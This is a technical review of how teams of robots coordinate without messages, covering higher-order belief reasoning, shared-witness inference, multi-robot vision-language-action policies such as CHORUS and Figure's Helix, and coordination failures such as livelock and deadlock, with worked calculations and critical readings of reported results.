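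In *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations*, Reasoner and Bezzo (2026) applied higher-order reasoning to a search. Three robots explore an area for a task whose location none of them knows, and all three must be present to complete it. Each robot heads for the edge of its explored area that lies most directly away from its teammates' average position. Because they all follow this rule, one robot, blue, can use it to predict the path of another, red, long after losing sight of red. These predictions are blue's first-order beliefs.

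Blue also tracks where red expects blue to be. If blue has to drive around an obstacle that red doesn't know about, red's simulation of blue becomes wrong and red can't detect the error, so blue returns to the position red would predict. In the simulations, robots normally drove at 1 metre per second but could speed up to 1.25 to catch up, so a robot 10 metres behind its expected position would need 40 seconds. As in legible motion, the robot makes an effort to be predictable, but here its teammates cannot see it.

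In Reasoner and Bezzo's main example, the blue robot finds the task first. It can wait there, keep exploring or fetch a teammate. The team finishes only when its last member arrives, so blue compares arrival times. Suppose it predicts that green will find the task in 60 seconds and red in 200. Fetching green would save no time, because the team would still have to wait for red. If blue could get red and itself to the task in 120 seconds, the team would finish 80 seconds sooner, so blue would go to fetch red.

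Green then reaches the task and finds nobody there. It searches its record of past estimates of blue's position for the first moment when the task would have been within range of blue's sensors. It then reconstructs blue's decision at that moment, using what blue would have believed about red and green. Green concludes that blue found the task earlier and left to fetch red, so it removes "fetch red" from its own options and waits.

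The reconstruction depends on green's record. If blue had taken an unexpected detour past the task, green's simulation might not show blue going near it. Green could then leave to fetch red as well.

Blue still has to redirect red without telling it anything. To do this, it uses a rule that all the robots share. Whenever a robot sees a teammate, it measures the distance between the teammate's actual and predicted positions. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the robot takes this as evidence that the teammate has found the task and changed its plans. The robot then heads instead for the unexplored edge most directly away from that teammate.

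Blue can exploit this reaction by appearing on the far side of red from the task. The point it aims for is

x_meet = x_red + (S − σ) d,

where x_red is red's predicted position, S is the range of red's sensors, σ is a small margin and d is a unit vector pointing from the task towards red. If red is 50 metres east of the task, its sensors reach 20 metres and the margin is 1 metre, blue should appear 69 metres east of the task. Red then turns west. It doesn't know where the task is, but it is now searching in the right direction.

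Because red is moving, blue calculates a meeting point for each future moment and chooses the earliest one it can reach. A controller then samples many possible routes and penalises those that would bring blue into red's view on the wrong side and so send red away from the task. After the meeting, blue predicts red's new path and tries again if that path would not lead to the task soon enough.

The appearance works much like a one-bit message whose meaning the designers fixed in advance. It can also be wrong, because a robot that has strayed due to a wheel fault would look the same to red as one that had found the task. The system keeps a probability for every combination of robots that might know about the task (eight combinations for three robots) and updates these probabilities after sightings, missed sightings and interceptions. But it changes them by fixed factors that the designers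 chose, whereas full Bayesian inference would calculate how likely each event is under each explanation.

### What the higher-order beliefs achieved

Reasoner and Bezzo ran 600 simulated trials with teams of two, three and four robots, half in empty areas and half among five obstacles. The new method matched or beat a first-order baseline in 93.3% of trials and was slower in the other 40 or so. Many results were exact ties, because a robot that found the task often calculated that its teammates would arrive before it could fetch them. When a robot decided to fetch its teammates, the team saved an average of 169 seconds, or 20.8%. The paper's graph of these times labels them as the improved trials, so the average may leave out fetches that slowed the team down.

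In one four-robot trial, the green robot found the task and set out to fetch red and then orange. Red arrived at the task while green was still fetching orange, inferred what green had probably been doing, and went to fetch blue, the only robot left. The team finished in 529 seconds, 333 seconds faster than the baseline.

Reasoner and Bezzo also tried the method on teams of two and three physical robots, which moved at about 0.1 metres per second and had a sensing range of 0.75 metres. In the example they report, three robots finished in 115 seconds, compared with 199 for the baseline. They describe this as a 57.8% reduction, but the new time is 57.8% of the baseline, so the reduction was 42%. This run shows that the method can work on physical robots, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it does.

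The baseline robots used their first-order beliefs only to spread out, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of fetching a teammate from the benefit of second- and third-order beliefs. A robot with first-order beliefs could also fetch a teammate, though it would be worse at predicting what the others had already done.

The earlier study by Bramblett and colleagues makes a cleaner comparison because robots with and without higher-order beliefs attempted the same tasks. These robots could observe each other throughout, but some measured distances and others only angles. In one simulation, a drone and a ground vehicle had to choose the same meeting place. With first-order beliefs, the drone did not account for how its movements looked to the vehicle, and they ended up at the farther place. With higher-order beliefs, it first made small movements to reduce the uncertainty, and they met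 at the nearer one. As teams grew from two robots to five, the success rate fell steeply with first-order beliefs but not with higher-order ones. These results support using higher-order beliefs when teammates are visible, but there is less evidence that they help when teammates stay hidden for long periods.

### Watching the same outsider

Mehlman and colleagues handle the drifting simulations differently. All the robots watch the same actor outside the team, called a witness, and infer the team's state from how it reacts. The witness might be an animal the robots are herding or a hostile drone they are blocking.

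Suppose two robots are herding an animal, and each robot pushes it directly away with a strength of 1 divided by the robot's distance from the animal in metres. Robot A is 2 metres west of the animal, so it contributes a push of 0.5 to the east. A sees the animal moving east with strength 0.5 and north with strength 0.25. By subtracting its own push, A can work out that its teammate must be 4 metres south of the animal, even though it can't see the teammate.

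Watching the witness also helps keep the robots' beliefs consistent. In these experiments, a robot could observe only one actor at a time. If each robot watched the actor it was least sure about, their beliefs would diverge. When they all watch the witness, they feed similar information into identical copies of one network and get similar answers. Each new observation pulls their estimates back towards the same evidence.

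*The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) found that even simulated agents that exchange messages can converge on a false belief, which measures of agreement do not reveal. Mehlman and colleagues therefore measured accuracy as well as agreement, and both were better with the shared witness in all five of their test environments.

Training has two stages. In the first, the robots learn what to do when they can see everything. A hand-written central controller demonstrates the task, and a policy for individual robots learns to imitate it. Reinforcement learning then improves this policy, with an extra reward for choosing the same actions as the controller.

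In the second stage, the trained robots run through several thousand simulated episodes, and a belief network learns to estimate the team's state from the witness's recent movements. The network also receives its own previous estimate, which keeps its output steady. During training, it receives the true state plus random noise instead, so that it learns to handle errors in its own estimates. Where robots have interchangeable roles, training doesn't penalize the network for swapping them, so if teammates are at points P and Q, it may list them in either order. At run time, every robot carries a copy of both networks and feeds the estimated state to the policy in place of the real one.

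Mehlman and colleagues ran each method for 1,000 episodes in each environment. The baseline robots chose which actor to observe and simulated the others, much as Ito and Kamimura's robots do. The last column gives the results for robots that could see everything.

| Environment | Witness | Shared witness | Baseline | Full view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herding prey to a goal | The prey | 92.0% | 13.3% | 100.0% |
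| Keeping a football from an opponent | The opponent | 36.8% | 0.0% | 67.3% |
| Shielding a caravan with drones | A hostile drone | 74.7% | 9.8% | 99.1% |
| Putting out a spreading fire | The fire | 71.0% | 49.3% | 98.6% |
| Meeting demand in a market | A supplier of materials | 97.5% | 38.3% | 97.5% |

Sampling error is at most about 3 percentage points either way, so the gaps are real within these simulations. But the choice of witness isn't their only cause, because the shared-witness robots used a trained network while the baseline used hand-built models. The baseline also assumed that teammates followed the central controller, but they actually ran a policy trained to imitate it. This small mismatch could grow while a teammate was out of view.

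Football was the hardest case even when the robots had a full view. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that the opponent mostly chases the ball, so its movements reveal little about where the other players are. Observing another agent helps only if that agent reacts to the facts the robots need.

If the animal in the earlier example had three robots around it, A could work out the combined push of the other two but not their individual positions, because many pairs of positions would produce the same push. Similarly, the network was good at estimating the team's average position, but as poor as the baseline at estimating how individual robots differed. Knowing the average position is enough for a team that needs to surround something, but probably not for one that needs to know which robot is holding which corner.

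The researchers used this to handle larger teams. For a herding team of 40, the network estimated only the centre, direction and shape of an ellipse around the group. For a market with 60 producers, it estimated the average stockpile and the 10th and 90th percentiles. In both cases, the success rate was nearly the same as with a full view. There was no baseline, because simulating that many teammates one by one was impractical.

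All of these results come from simulations in which each witness followed the same fixed policy in testing as it had in training, so none changed its behaviour to mislead the team. Falco (2026), in *How a group that cannot communicate knows itself by its enemy*, analyses mathematically what a strategic opponent would do. Hiding the team's situation can interfere with the opponent's own aims, so the opponent will mislead the team only if it values the resulting harm to the team more than what it gives up.

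Falco proposes an experiment that shows how the team can influence this choice. An observer reports the result of a coin toss to three people, gaining 6 points for telling the truth and losing 5 for each person who guesses correctly. If one person has committed to follow the report and the others ignore it, the observer scores 1 point more by telling the truth than by lying. If two people follow it, the observer scores 4 points less by telling the truth, so it lies. The team can therefore get better information by promising to use it less. In one of Falco's models, full trust is safe only if the opponent's stake in its own aims grows in proportion to the size of the team, which would make a 60-member team easier to mislead than a small one. Falco has not tested the theory on robots.

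### What the robots must share in advance

Both approaches replace messages during the job with agreement beforehand.

| | Reasoner and Bezzo | Mehlman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics models | Every robot carries a model of how each teammate moves | The training simulator models the team and the witness; the robots carry no explicit model |
| Decision rules | The same rules for exploring, reacting to surprises and choosing whom to fetch | Copies of the same trained policy |
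| Training | None | A hand-written controller, then a policy, then a belief network |
| Needed during the job | Occasional sightings of teammates | Regular sight of the witness |

Reasoner and Bezzo's robots can work in a new building without retraining, but the designers have to write down every rule and option, and the tests covered only one task at a time. Mehlman and colleagues' robots can learn relationships that nobody could easily write down, but they would probably need retraining for a witness that behaves differently. In either system, a software update that reached only half the fleet could make the robots' predictions of each other wrong.

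Sharing the same rules can also make coordination harder. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave identical language-model agents a set of targets to collect without exchanging messages. Some targets needed exactly one agent and others needed all of them at once. Agents that tried to predict each other succeeded in 71.1% of episodes. They predicted a teammate's choice with over 90% accuracy when they all had to choose the same target, but with only about 30% accuracy when they had to split up. Each agent predicted its teammates by copying its own reasoning, so when they had to split up, they chose the same target, corrected themselves in the same way and collided again. This is a form of livelock.

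The success rate rose to 99.6% when each agent instead worked out a division of labour from the scene and took the part that matched its publicly known role. These were software agents choosing from a list, but identical robots could fail in the same way. Reasoner and Bezzo's robots usually avoid this because they reach the task at different times and from different places. Two robots that arrived together from opposite sides might each conclude that the other was about to fetch red, and stay put. A rule that the lower-numbered robot goes would break the tie without either robot sending a message.

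## Learned policies that coordinate from camera images

A network trained on camera images can coordinate a robot with its teammate without explicitly estimating where the teammate is and what it will do, as a robot usually must to predict a hidden teammate. In imitation learning, people steer the robots through a task many times, and the network learns to reproduce each robot's next movements from what its cameras showed at that moment. Many of those images include the teammate, so if the operators nearly always had one robot lift a basket just after the other's gripper had closed, a closed gripper in the image becomes a cue to lift.

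Suppose the demonstrations contain 1,000 images in which the robot holds its handle and waits. In 500 of them the partner's gripper is open, and the operator lifts within the next second in only 10. In the other 500 the gripper is closed, and the operator lifts within the next second in 450. A network that fits these data well will lift 2% of the time when the gripper is open and 90% of the time when it is closed. It can do this without modeling its partner's goals. It may not even use the gripper, because something else in the image could change at the same moment, such as the far handle disappearing behind the partner's fingers.

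People who build such policies often say that a robot "infers its partner's intent". This is an interpretation of the robot's behaviour, and weaker ones may fit just as well:

- The robot follows a memorised routine, and its partner follows a matching one at the same pace.
- The robot reacts to the object, and would do the same if something else moved it.
- The robot reacts to where its partner is now.
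- The robot uses its partner's movement to anticipate what the partner will do next.

Only the last of these should be called "intent". Experimenters can tell them apart by taking control of the partner. If the partner departs from its usual script, a memorised routine should fail. Moving the object and the partner separately shows which of them the robot follows. To test anticipation, experimenters could send the partner towards one of two corners while keeping everything else in the scene the same. A robot that anticipates should choose the other corner before its partner arrives, and switch if the partner turns around early.

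Another option is an ablation, removing one part of a system to see what it contributed. For example, experimenters might blank out the partner in the robot's images, but the policy could then fail merely because the edited images look unfamiliar.

### The bed-making video

In a May 2026 video from Figure AI, two humanoids tidy a bedroom in under two minutes. They open doors, hang up a garment, put headphones on a stand, close a book, push a chair under a desk and press a bin's pedal with one foot. Standing on opposite sides of the bed, they spread the comforter and smooth out its wrinkles. Figure says a single learned vision-language-action (VLA) model does all of this, with no shared planner or central coordinator. According to the company, each robot infers its partner's intent "from motion alone" and revises its predictions tens of times a second as the cloth folds and slides.

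The robots may also signal each other by nodding. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote on X that the coordination is entirely visual and includes head nods, according to TuttoTech's *Stufi di riordinare la stanza da letto?* (2026). La Nación's *Un vistazo al futuro* describes a nod as one robot's signal to the other to start a joint manoeuvre. This would still be implicit coordination, but recognising an agreed start signal is much easier than working out where a moving robot is heading. Figure could test what the nod contributes by repeating the task with the robots' heads held still.

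Figure did not publish the number of attempts, a success rate or any ablations, so we can't tell from a single video whether the pair succeeds nearly every time or once in 20 attempts. Twenty attempts of two minutes each would take only 40 minutes plus the time to reset the room. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robots Tidy a Bedroom, Hinting at Bigger Home Automation Leap* reports that Adcock also wrote that the robots are better at making beds "than most humans", but Figure's account of the demonstration includes no comparison with people.

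Helix-02 depended on data from the places where the robot would later work, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). If the training data came from this bedroom, with this bed and comforter, a memorised routine could work much better there than in an unfamiliar room.

Figure did publish such numbers for the next version, Helix 2.5, in September 2026. It tested the system on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were not in the training data. Infobae reports that Figure set the scoring rules in advance. To pass the bed-making test, the robot had to bring the pillows and both corners of the comforter into the top third of the bed and leave the cloth smooth. It had one minute for each pillow and each side. Partial results earned no credit, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure.

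The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Alexander Levi in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A version trained on the same task data, but without earlier training on videos of people, completed about 9%. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes one robot working in each home, so these results don't show how often a pair would succeed.

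### One network for the whole team

In June 2026, a Stanford team published *CHORUS* (Doshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of the same kind of coordination. The team fine-tuned π0.5, an existing VLA with about 3 billion parameters, by training it further on a small set of new examples. The original model had learned from robots working alone. The new examples came from teams of two or three wheeled robots with arms, of three types. Each robot then ran its own copy of the fine-tuned network, using only its own cameras and joint positions.

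For two-robot tasks, one operator steered both robots, with a phone in each hand, and a second operator joined for the three-robot task. An operator steering both robots always knows what each is about to do, but the network has to reproduce the coordination using only one robot's images at a time. The researchers therefore chose ways of doing each task that kept the relevant teammate and the workspace visible to at least one of each robot's cameras throughout. CHORUS was not designed to handle teammates that are hidden from view, such as behind a shelf.

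Each training example covers a single robot and consists of its observation o, the sequence of actions A that the operator had it perform next, and a text prompt c that names the robot's type and role. The prompt stays the same for the whole task. Without it, the network would have to infer from the images which robot it was controlling.

The training method is flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a sensible sequence of actions. For each example, the program draws random noise ε and a number τ between 0 and 1, and blends the noise with the demonstrated actions:

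A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

The network v receives this blend, τ, the observation and the prompt, and has to estimate the difference between the noise and the actions. Training reduces the average squared error over all the robots' examples:

L = E ‖ v(A^τ, τ | o, c) − (ε − A) ‖².

Suppose the demonstrated action is a movement of 10 centimetres, the noise is 50 and τ is 0.75. The blend is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20, and the network should estimate the noise minus the action, which is 50 − 10 = 40. If it estimates 30, the squared error is 100. Subtracting a quarter of the correct estimate from the blend removes the remaining noise and recovers the action, since 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 10. At run time, the robot starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps.

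In this formula, the network gets information about the partner only from the pixels in o, with no separate input for the partner's actions, position or goal. Any coordination it learns therefore comes from cues in the images.

Because each robot samples its own noise, the robots can also make incompatible choices. If the operators had passed a table on the left in half the demonstrations and on the right in the rest, two robots choosing independently would pick different sides half the time. A central policy could choose both robots' sides together. CHORUS robots have to detect such a mismatch in their next images and correct it, though distinct roles and consistent demonstrations make this less common.

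### Running without a common clock

The robots do not wait for each other before acting. In the book and tape-measure tasks, a YAM robot executed 40 actions from each prediction at 30 actions a second, and a Kinova robot executed 20 at 15 a second, so each sequence lasted 1.33 seconds on either robot. When a robot finished its sequence, it requested another based on its latest images, even if its partner was still partway through its own. A slow connection to one robot therefore did not hold up the other, but Doshi and colleagues warn that large delays would still put the robots out of sync.

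Long sequences also limit how quickly a robot can react. A robot that has just started a 1.33-second sequence won't respond to a change until the sequence ends, and by then a partner moving at 0.2 metres per second has travelled 27 centimetres. In the basket task, each sequence lasted 3 seconds (30 actions at 10 per second). Delays like these are less of a problem in a slow handover than when a robot must react to a falling object. Doshi and colleagues say that tasks in which two grippers must open at exactly the same control step need central control.

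### How often the team succeeded

The researchers collected 25 to 45 demonstrations for each task and tested each policy 10 to 18 times:

| Task | Robots | Demonstrations | Test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a laundry basket onto a mat | 2 | 43 | 10 |
| Hold a tape measure and pull out the tape | 2 | 29 | 12 |
| Hand over a book | 2 | 45 | 18 |
| Open a door and carry a basket through it | 3 | 34 | 10 |

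On the three two-robot tasks, where half-finished attempts earned half credit, CHORUS had an average success rate 64 percentage points higher than separate diffusion policies trained from scratch. With the diffusion policies, one robot often continued before the other was ready. In the basket task, one robot began to move before its partner had gripped the other handle, and the basket slipped. The diffusion policies also mistook other objects for the tape measure, so the 64-point gap reflects better vision as well as better coordination. The study doesn't measure the two separately.

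The three-robot team succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. A Kinova opened the door and moved aside, and then two YAMs carried a basket of clothes through. The first YAM had no rear-facing camera and couldn't see when the doorway was clear, so it had to take its cue from the second YAM. It also had to pause when the second slowed down to avoid the door frame. With only ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%.

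Test conditions stayed close to those in the demonstrations. The laundry basket's position varied by 2 or 3 inches, the picture frame's position in the tape-measure task varied by about an inch, and the book had three possible positions. The researchers added unfamiliar objects to some two-robot scenes but did not test the robots in new rooms or with new partners.

### A partner that departs from the routine

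CHORUS also includes one of the tests that could show whether a policy responds to its partner. The YAM was scripted to grasp and lift the book, then move it left or right of its usual place. The Kinova ran the learned policy and had to follow the book to complete the handover. The researchers compared the shared network with a version with a separate network for each robot. Both versions started from the same pretrained model and had performed about equally well when nothing unusual happened.

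| Direction of the change | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Right | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Total | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). With separate networks, the Kinova mostly failed by closing its gripper where the book had usually been in training, as you would expect from a robot repeating a memorised routine. The shared network's 17 successes are good evidence that its policy relied on the camera images.

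These results are weaker evidence that the Kinova inferred intent. The book and the YAM's arm moved together, so the Kinova could have succeeded by tracking the book and ignoring its partner. It could also have responded after the movement instead of anticipating it. The YAM followed a script and did not react to the Kinova, so the test covers only one side of a normal interaction.

Doshi and colleagues suggest that sharing helps because the network has learned both sides of every handover, and so represents what the partner is doing. It may instead help because the shared network learned from more varied images than the separate networks did. Training the separate networks on equally varied images would help decide between these explanations. Sharing also saves computing resources, since three separate networks would have 9 billion parameters in total, but any flaw in the shared network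 is present in every robot.

### Practice after imitation

A policy trained only to imitate doesn't learn from its own mistakes. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning*, Xu, Wong and colleagues (2026) let policies trained by the CHORUS method practise. One failure they wanted to remove was that, in handovers between two physical arms, the giving robot sometimes opened its gripper before the other had a secure hold.

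When a team fails, it isn't obvious which robot should change. Xu and colleagues trained a critic, a network that predicts the team's eventual score, and had it reveal the robots' actions one at a time. A robot's advantage is the change in the prediction when its action becomes known:

A_m = Q(s, a₁, …, a_m) − Q(s, a₁, …, a_(m−1)).

Suppose the critic predicts a score of −60 given neither action, −50 given only the left arm's action, and −75 given both. The left arm's advantage is then +10 and the right arm's is −25. The researchers would keep the left arm's action as a training example and discard the right arm's, even if the attempt as a whole failed.

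In a second round of practice, the vision-language-action model (VLA) stayed unchanged while a small network learned to choose the noise from which the VLA starts. Different noise leads to different actions, but they still resemble the movements the VLA has learned. The usual methods add random variation to each robot's actions independently, which can ruin a joint lift. Choosing the noise raised the average success rate on four difficult simulated tasks to 69.0%, compared with 60.1% and 61.5% for two of the usual methods.

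Practice raised the success rate on the same four tasks from 42.8% with imitation alone to 56.0% with the filtered examples and 69.0% after the second round. With two physical arms, the two rounds together raised the success rate by an average of 44 percentage points over three tasks. Xu and colleagues also gave every robot the image from a shared third-person camera, which the original CHORUS robots did not have, so the 42.8% does not measure how well CHORUS would do on these tasks with only the robots' own cameras.

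### Training robots to represent each other

The training objective in CHORUS does not refer to the partner robot. Other researchers add terms that encourage each robot's network to represent its partner. *Latent Theory of Mind* (He, Schwager and colleagues, 2025) does this for two arms, each with its own diffusion policy. The system, LatentToM, is named after theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and want.

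Each arm has a camera on its wrist, and both receive images from a fixed camera that overlooks the workspace. The network for each arm computes two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise its input. The ego embedding e summarises the arm's own wrist image and pose. The consensus embedding h summarises the image from the overhead view, and should be the same for both arms. A consensus loss penalises any difference:

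L_consensus = ‖ρ_A(h_A) − ρ_B(h_B)‖².

The functions ρ translate the two embeddings into a common space. If they leave the numbers unchanged, and arm A has (2, 5) while arm B has (3, 3), the loss is 1² + 2² = 5. The networks could reduce this loss to zero by always producing (0, 0), which would be perfect agreement about nothing. He and colleagues therefore add a prediction loss, in which each arm uses its consensus embedding to predict the other's ego embedding:

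L_prediction = ‖e_B − ψ_A(h_A, e_B)‖² + ‖e_A − ψ_B(h_B, e_A)‖².

A third loss gives each arm's embedding a confidence score and pulls the less reliable embedding towards the more reliable one.

The prediction loss has a weakness. The predictor ψ_A is supposed to infer e_B from h_A, but it also receives e_B as an input. Its attention mechanism uses h_A to weight the parts of e_B, then outputs their weighted mixture. If e_B enters as a single item, that item gets all the weight whatever h_A contains. The predictor may then do well by copying e_B, so a low prediction loss does not show that the consensus embedding contains anything about the partner.

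Success on the task is better evidence. The two arms had to pour coffee beans from a cup into a small pot and return to their resting positions. He and colleagues ran each method 15 times:

| Method | Complete successes |
|---|---|
| One central policy for both arms | 15 |
| Separate policies without the extra losses | 7 |
| Separate policies with a simpler consensus loss | 9 |
| LatentToM without messages | 13 |
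| LatentToM with one exchange per decision | 14 |

In LatentToM's two failures without messages, the beans went into the pot but an arm did not return to rest. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the difference between 13 and 7 successes, and about 0.2 for 13 and 9. This is some evidence for the complete method, but little for the prediction and confidence losses in particular.

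The version with messages addresses a problem of timing. Each diffusion policy takes a while to compute its actions, so the arms' embeddings can drift apart, and the arms may then react to each other's corrections in a livelock. Before each decision, the arms exchange consensus embeddings and move them closer together:

new h_A = (1 − η) h_A + η h_B, and likewise for B.

With η at 0.25, values of 2 and 6 become 3 and 5 after one step, and 3.5 and 4.5 after two. In a second task, the arms had to push a T-shaped block without letting it turn, after the researchers had altered the friction under its two sides. The arms completed the task with messages and only partly completed it without them, though He and colleagues report no success rates for this task.

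The two arms exchange no messages, but both depend on the same overhead camera. This makes agreement easier, because their consensus embeddings start from the same view. It also means an obstruction in front of the camera can cause errors in both arms.

### Learning from the partner's future

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Collaborative Dynamics into Latent Space for Implicit Coordination*, do without the shared camera. Their system, CLS-DP, comes closest to training a robot to anticipate its partners. During training, an encoder network sees how all the robots will move over the next eight steps and compresses this into a code z. A second network has to predict z from one robot's current image and the task instruction. The loss for robot i is

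L = β × KL( q(z | all robots' future movements) ‖ p(z | robot i's image, instruction) ) + reconstruction error.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from the prediction p. This term penalizes the encoder for including anything that robot i could not have predicted from its own image. The reconstruction error measures how well a decoder can recover everyone's future movements from z and robot i's current state, which makes z informative about the partners. After training, the robots discard the encoder and decoder, and each uses its predicted z to guide a diffusion policy.

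Park and colleagues tested CLS-DP only in simulation, on six tasks with teams of two to four arms and 100 episodes per task. Its average success rate was 38%, compared with 9% for the same policy without z and 20% for the best central policy. CLS-DP succeeded in 61% of attempts at lifting a barrier, where the best central policy reached 72%, but in only 8% at "Take Photo", in which four arms position an object and a camera and press the shutter.

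The researchers also produced attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a policy's actions. With z, the highlights covered the joints and grippers of both the robot and its teammates, while without z they mostly covered the robot's own. This is evidence that the policy used what it saw of its teammates, but it doesn't show whether the policy anticipated their actions. The maps come from a successful attempt at Take Photo, a task where most attempts failed. In that example, the policy without z also failed to pick up an object that needed no coordination, so the code may improve individual skills too.

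Xu and colleagues also used Take Photo, where a fine-tuned VLA succeeded in 55% of attempts before any practice and 88% afterwards. Their robots shared a camera image, so the set-ups differ, but the gap in success rates is large enough to suggest that a pretrained model can matter more than a special loss for coordination. Pretrained policies also did far better than those trained from scratch in the CHORUS comparison.

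### Coordinating through the load

Robots that hold the same object can also sense each other through it. In *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport*, Pandit, Shrestha and Fern (2025) trained four-legged robots to carry a box by pressing flat pads against different sides of it. The system, decPLM, uses no cameras and relies mainly on each robot's sense of its own joints and movement. The robots don't exchange messages with each other, but they depend on a planner to give each one a place to press, a common start signal and velocity commands.

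The training reward is higher when points on each robot's body and arm are closer, measured by average squared distance, to where they would be if the robot were bolted to the load. The robots therefore learn to behave as if a rigid frame connected them, and each can respond to the others through changes in the force the load exerts on it.

Pandit and colleagues trained the policy with only two simulated robots, but it also worked with up to ten. As the team grew, the share of attempts in which the robots dropped a 2-kilogram box or failed to lift it fell from 5% to less than 1%. At 15 kilograms, well above the 2-kilogram limit used in training, the failure rate was 18% if the robots had continuous updates on the position of their contact points and 60% if they had only the starting position.

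Teams of two to four physical robots also lifted and moved boxes of 1 to 2 kilograms, using the version that receives the contact points only at the start. Pandit and colleagues give no success rates for these trials and describe a substantial gap between simulation and hardware. Weak arm motors limited the load, and soft boxes disrupted the contact cues.

A comforter connects two robots in a similar way, so Figure's robots could coordinate partly by watching the cloth. Moving the comforter without a second robot would show how much a robot relies on the cloth's movement.

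### What the robots share

| System | Shared during training | Shared at run time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix-02 | One policy, according to Figure; training details unpublished | No messages, according to Figure | A video |
| CHORUS | One network, trained on single-robot examples from the whole team | Identical weights; no camera images or messages | 10 to 18 physical attempts per task |
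| Xu and colleagues' version | Team outcomes, which the critic divides into credit for each robot | A third-person camera image | Simulation and two physical arms |
| LatentToM | Losses that compare the arms' embeddings | A third-person camera image; embeddings in one version | 15 physical attempts per method |
| CLS-DP | All robots' future movements | The task instruction | Simulation only |
| decPLM | One policy; critics that see every robot's observations | A start signal and a planner's commands | Simulation; physical trials without success rates |

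In principle, a central policy should do at least as well as robots that act only on their own observations. It did in the coffee task, succeeding in all 15 attempts. But in the CHORUS book handover, a central version of the same VLA succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 83% for CHORUS. With 18 attempts each, the gap could be due to chance. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the central version did worse because π0.5 had been trained on images from one robot at a time, so images from two robots were unlike its training data. Pretraining on data from robot teams might reverse the result, but the large robot datasets come overwhelmingly from robots working alone.

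The camera-based systems can use only what appears in an image. If a teammate is behind a wall, the robot can't see its movements, and training on more demonstrations won't provide that information. *RoboTalk* (2026) instead trains small vision-language models to exchange messages in ordinary language while they choose which skill to use next. Its training data come from simulation and combine camera images, messages and actions. A robot trained this way could report what only it can see, if the link between the robots works.

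## How robots misread each other

Robots that share a goal can still fail to reach it because they misjudge each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls this miscoordination when agents have the same clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it, and conflict when their objectives differ. Agents have the same objective only if they prefer exactly the same outcomes. For example, a jam between two delivery robots at a lift door is conflict if each robot earns credit for reaching the lift first, but miscoordination if their owner rewards both for the total number of deliveries.

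Miscoordination and conflict need different remedies. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that communication standards, shared conventions and good error handling can reduce miscoordination. Conflict comes from incentives, so it can persist even when the agents understand each other perfectly. The owner of a fleet can give every robot the same objective, which leaves miscoordination as the main concern.

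### One robot starts too early

In the CHORUS experiments, a basket slipped because one robot moved off before the other had gripped its handle. Doshi and colleagues saw this kind of mismatch in all three two-robot tasks when the robots used policies trained from scratch.

Imitation learning may encourage a robot to lift when its own gripper closes, without waiting for its partner's. One operator steered both robots in the demonstrations and may have closed both grippers at nearly the same moment. A robot's own closed gripper would then predict a lift almost as well as its partner's, so the network could learn the wrong cue and still make few errors on the training data. The mistake would show only when the partner closed its gripper late.

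Demonstrations in which the partner is deliberately late would separate the two cues, because they would include many images where the robot's own gripper is closed but it should wait. A robot could also lift its handle a centimetre and stop if the basket tilted.

Robots with poor timing can spill things as well as drop them. He and colleagues tested LatentToM on a coffee-pouring task in which an error of timing or position could send beans over the side of the pot. Arms with separate policies, trained without the extra losses, spilled a large amount in 8 of 15 attempts. Arms using LatentToM had no large spills, even when they exchanged no messages.

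### Each robot corrects for the other

He and colleagues also describe how two arms can enter a livelock, in which they keep moving but make no progress. One arm misinterprets a movement and reacts unnecessarily, its partner adjusts to that reaction, and the two keep adjusting to each other. Delay causes this because an arm may respond to a situation that its partner has already changed. He and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

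A simple calculation shows how two sensible corrections can cancel out. Suppose two arms hold a tray, and one end is d millimetres higher than the other. Each arm moves its own end to correct a share k of the difference. After one step, the difference is

d′ = (1 − 2k) d.

If each arm corrects the whole difference (k = 1), an 8-millimetre tilt becomes an 8-millimetre tilt the other way, and the tray keeps rocking indefinitely. If each arm corrects half, the tray is level after one step. The collision-avoidance method ORCA splits the correction in half for the same reason. LatentToM exchanges embeddings by the same formula, with η in place of k, so at η = 1 the arms would only swap embeddings.

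Delay can spoil even the half-and-half rule. If both arms respond to the tilt as it was one step earlier, then

d(t + 1) = d(t) − 2k d(t − 1).

With k = ½, a tilt that starts at 8 millimetres repeats the sequence 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0 indefinitely. With k = ¼, it goes 8, 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0 and dies away. Arms with old information should therefore make smaller corrections, even though this makes them respond more slowly when the information is fresh. Letting only one arm correct has the same effect as halving k.

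### Each robot waits for the other

In a deadlock, robots stop because they are waiting for each other. He and colleagues list excessive waiting among the effects of out-of-date information, but do not report how often it happens.

Two robots trained by imitation can also learn to wait for each other. Suppose demonstrations at a doorway nearly always show a robot letting a stationary partner go first, so the trained policy has a 2% chance of setting off each second. When two such robots meet, the chance that at least one sets off is about 4% per second, so they wait about 25 seconds on average. If the policy always took its most probable action, they would never move.

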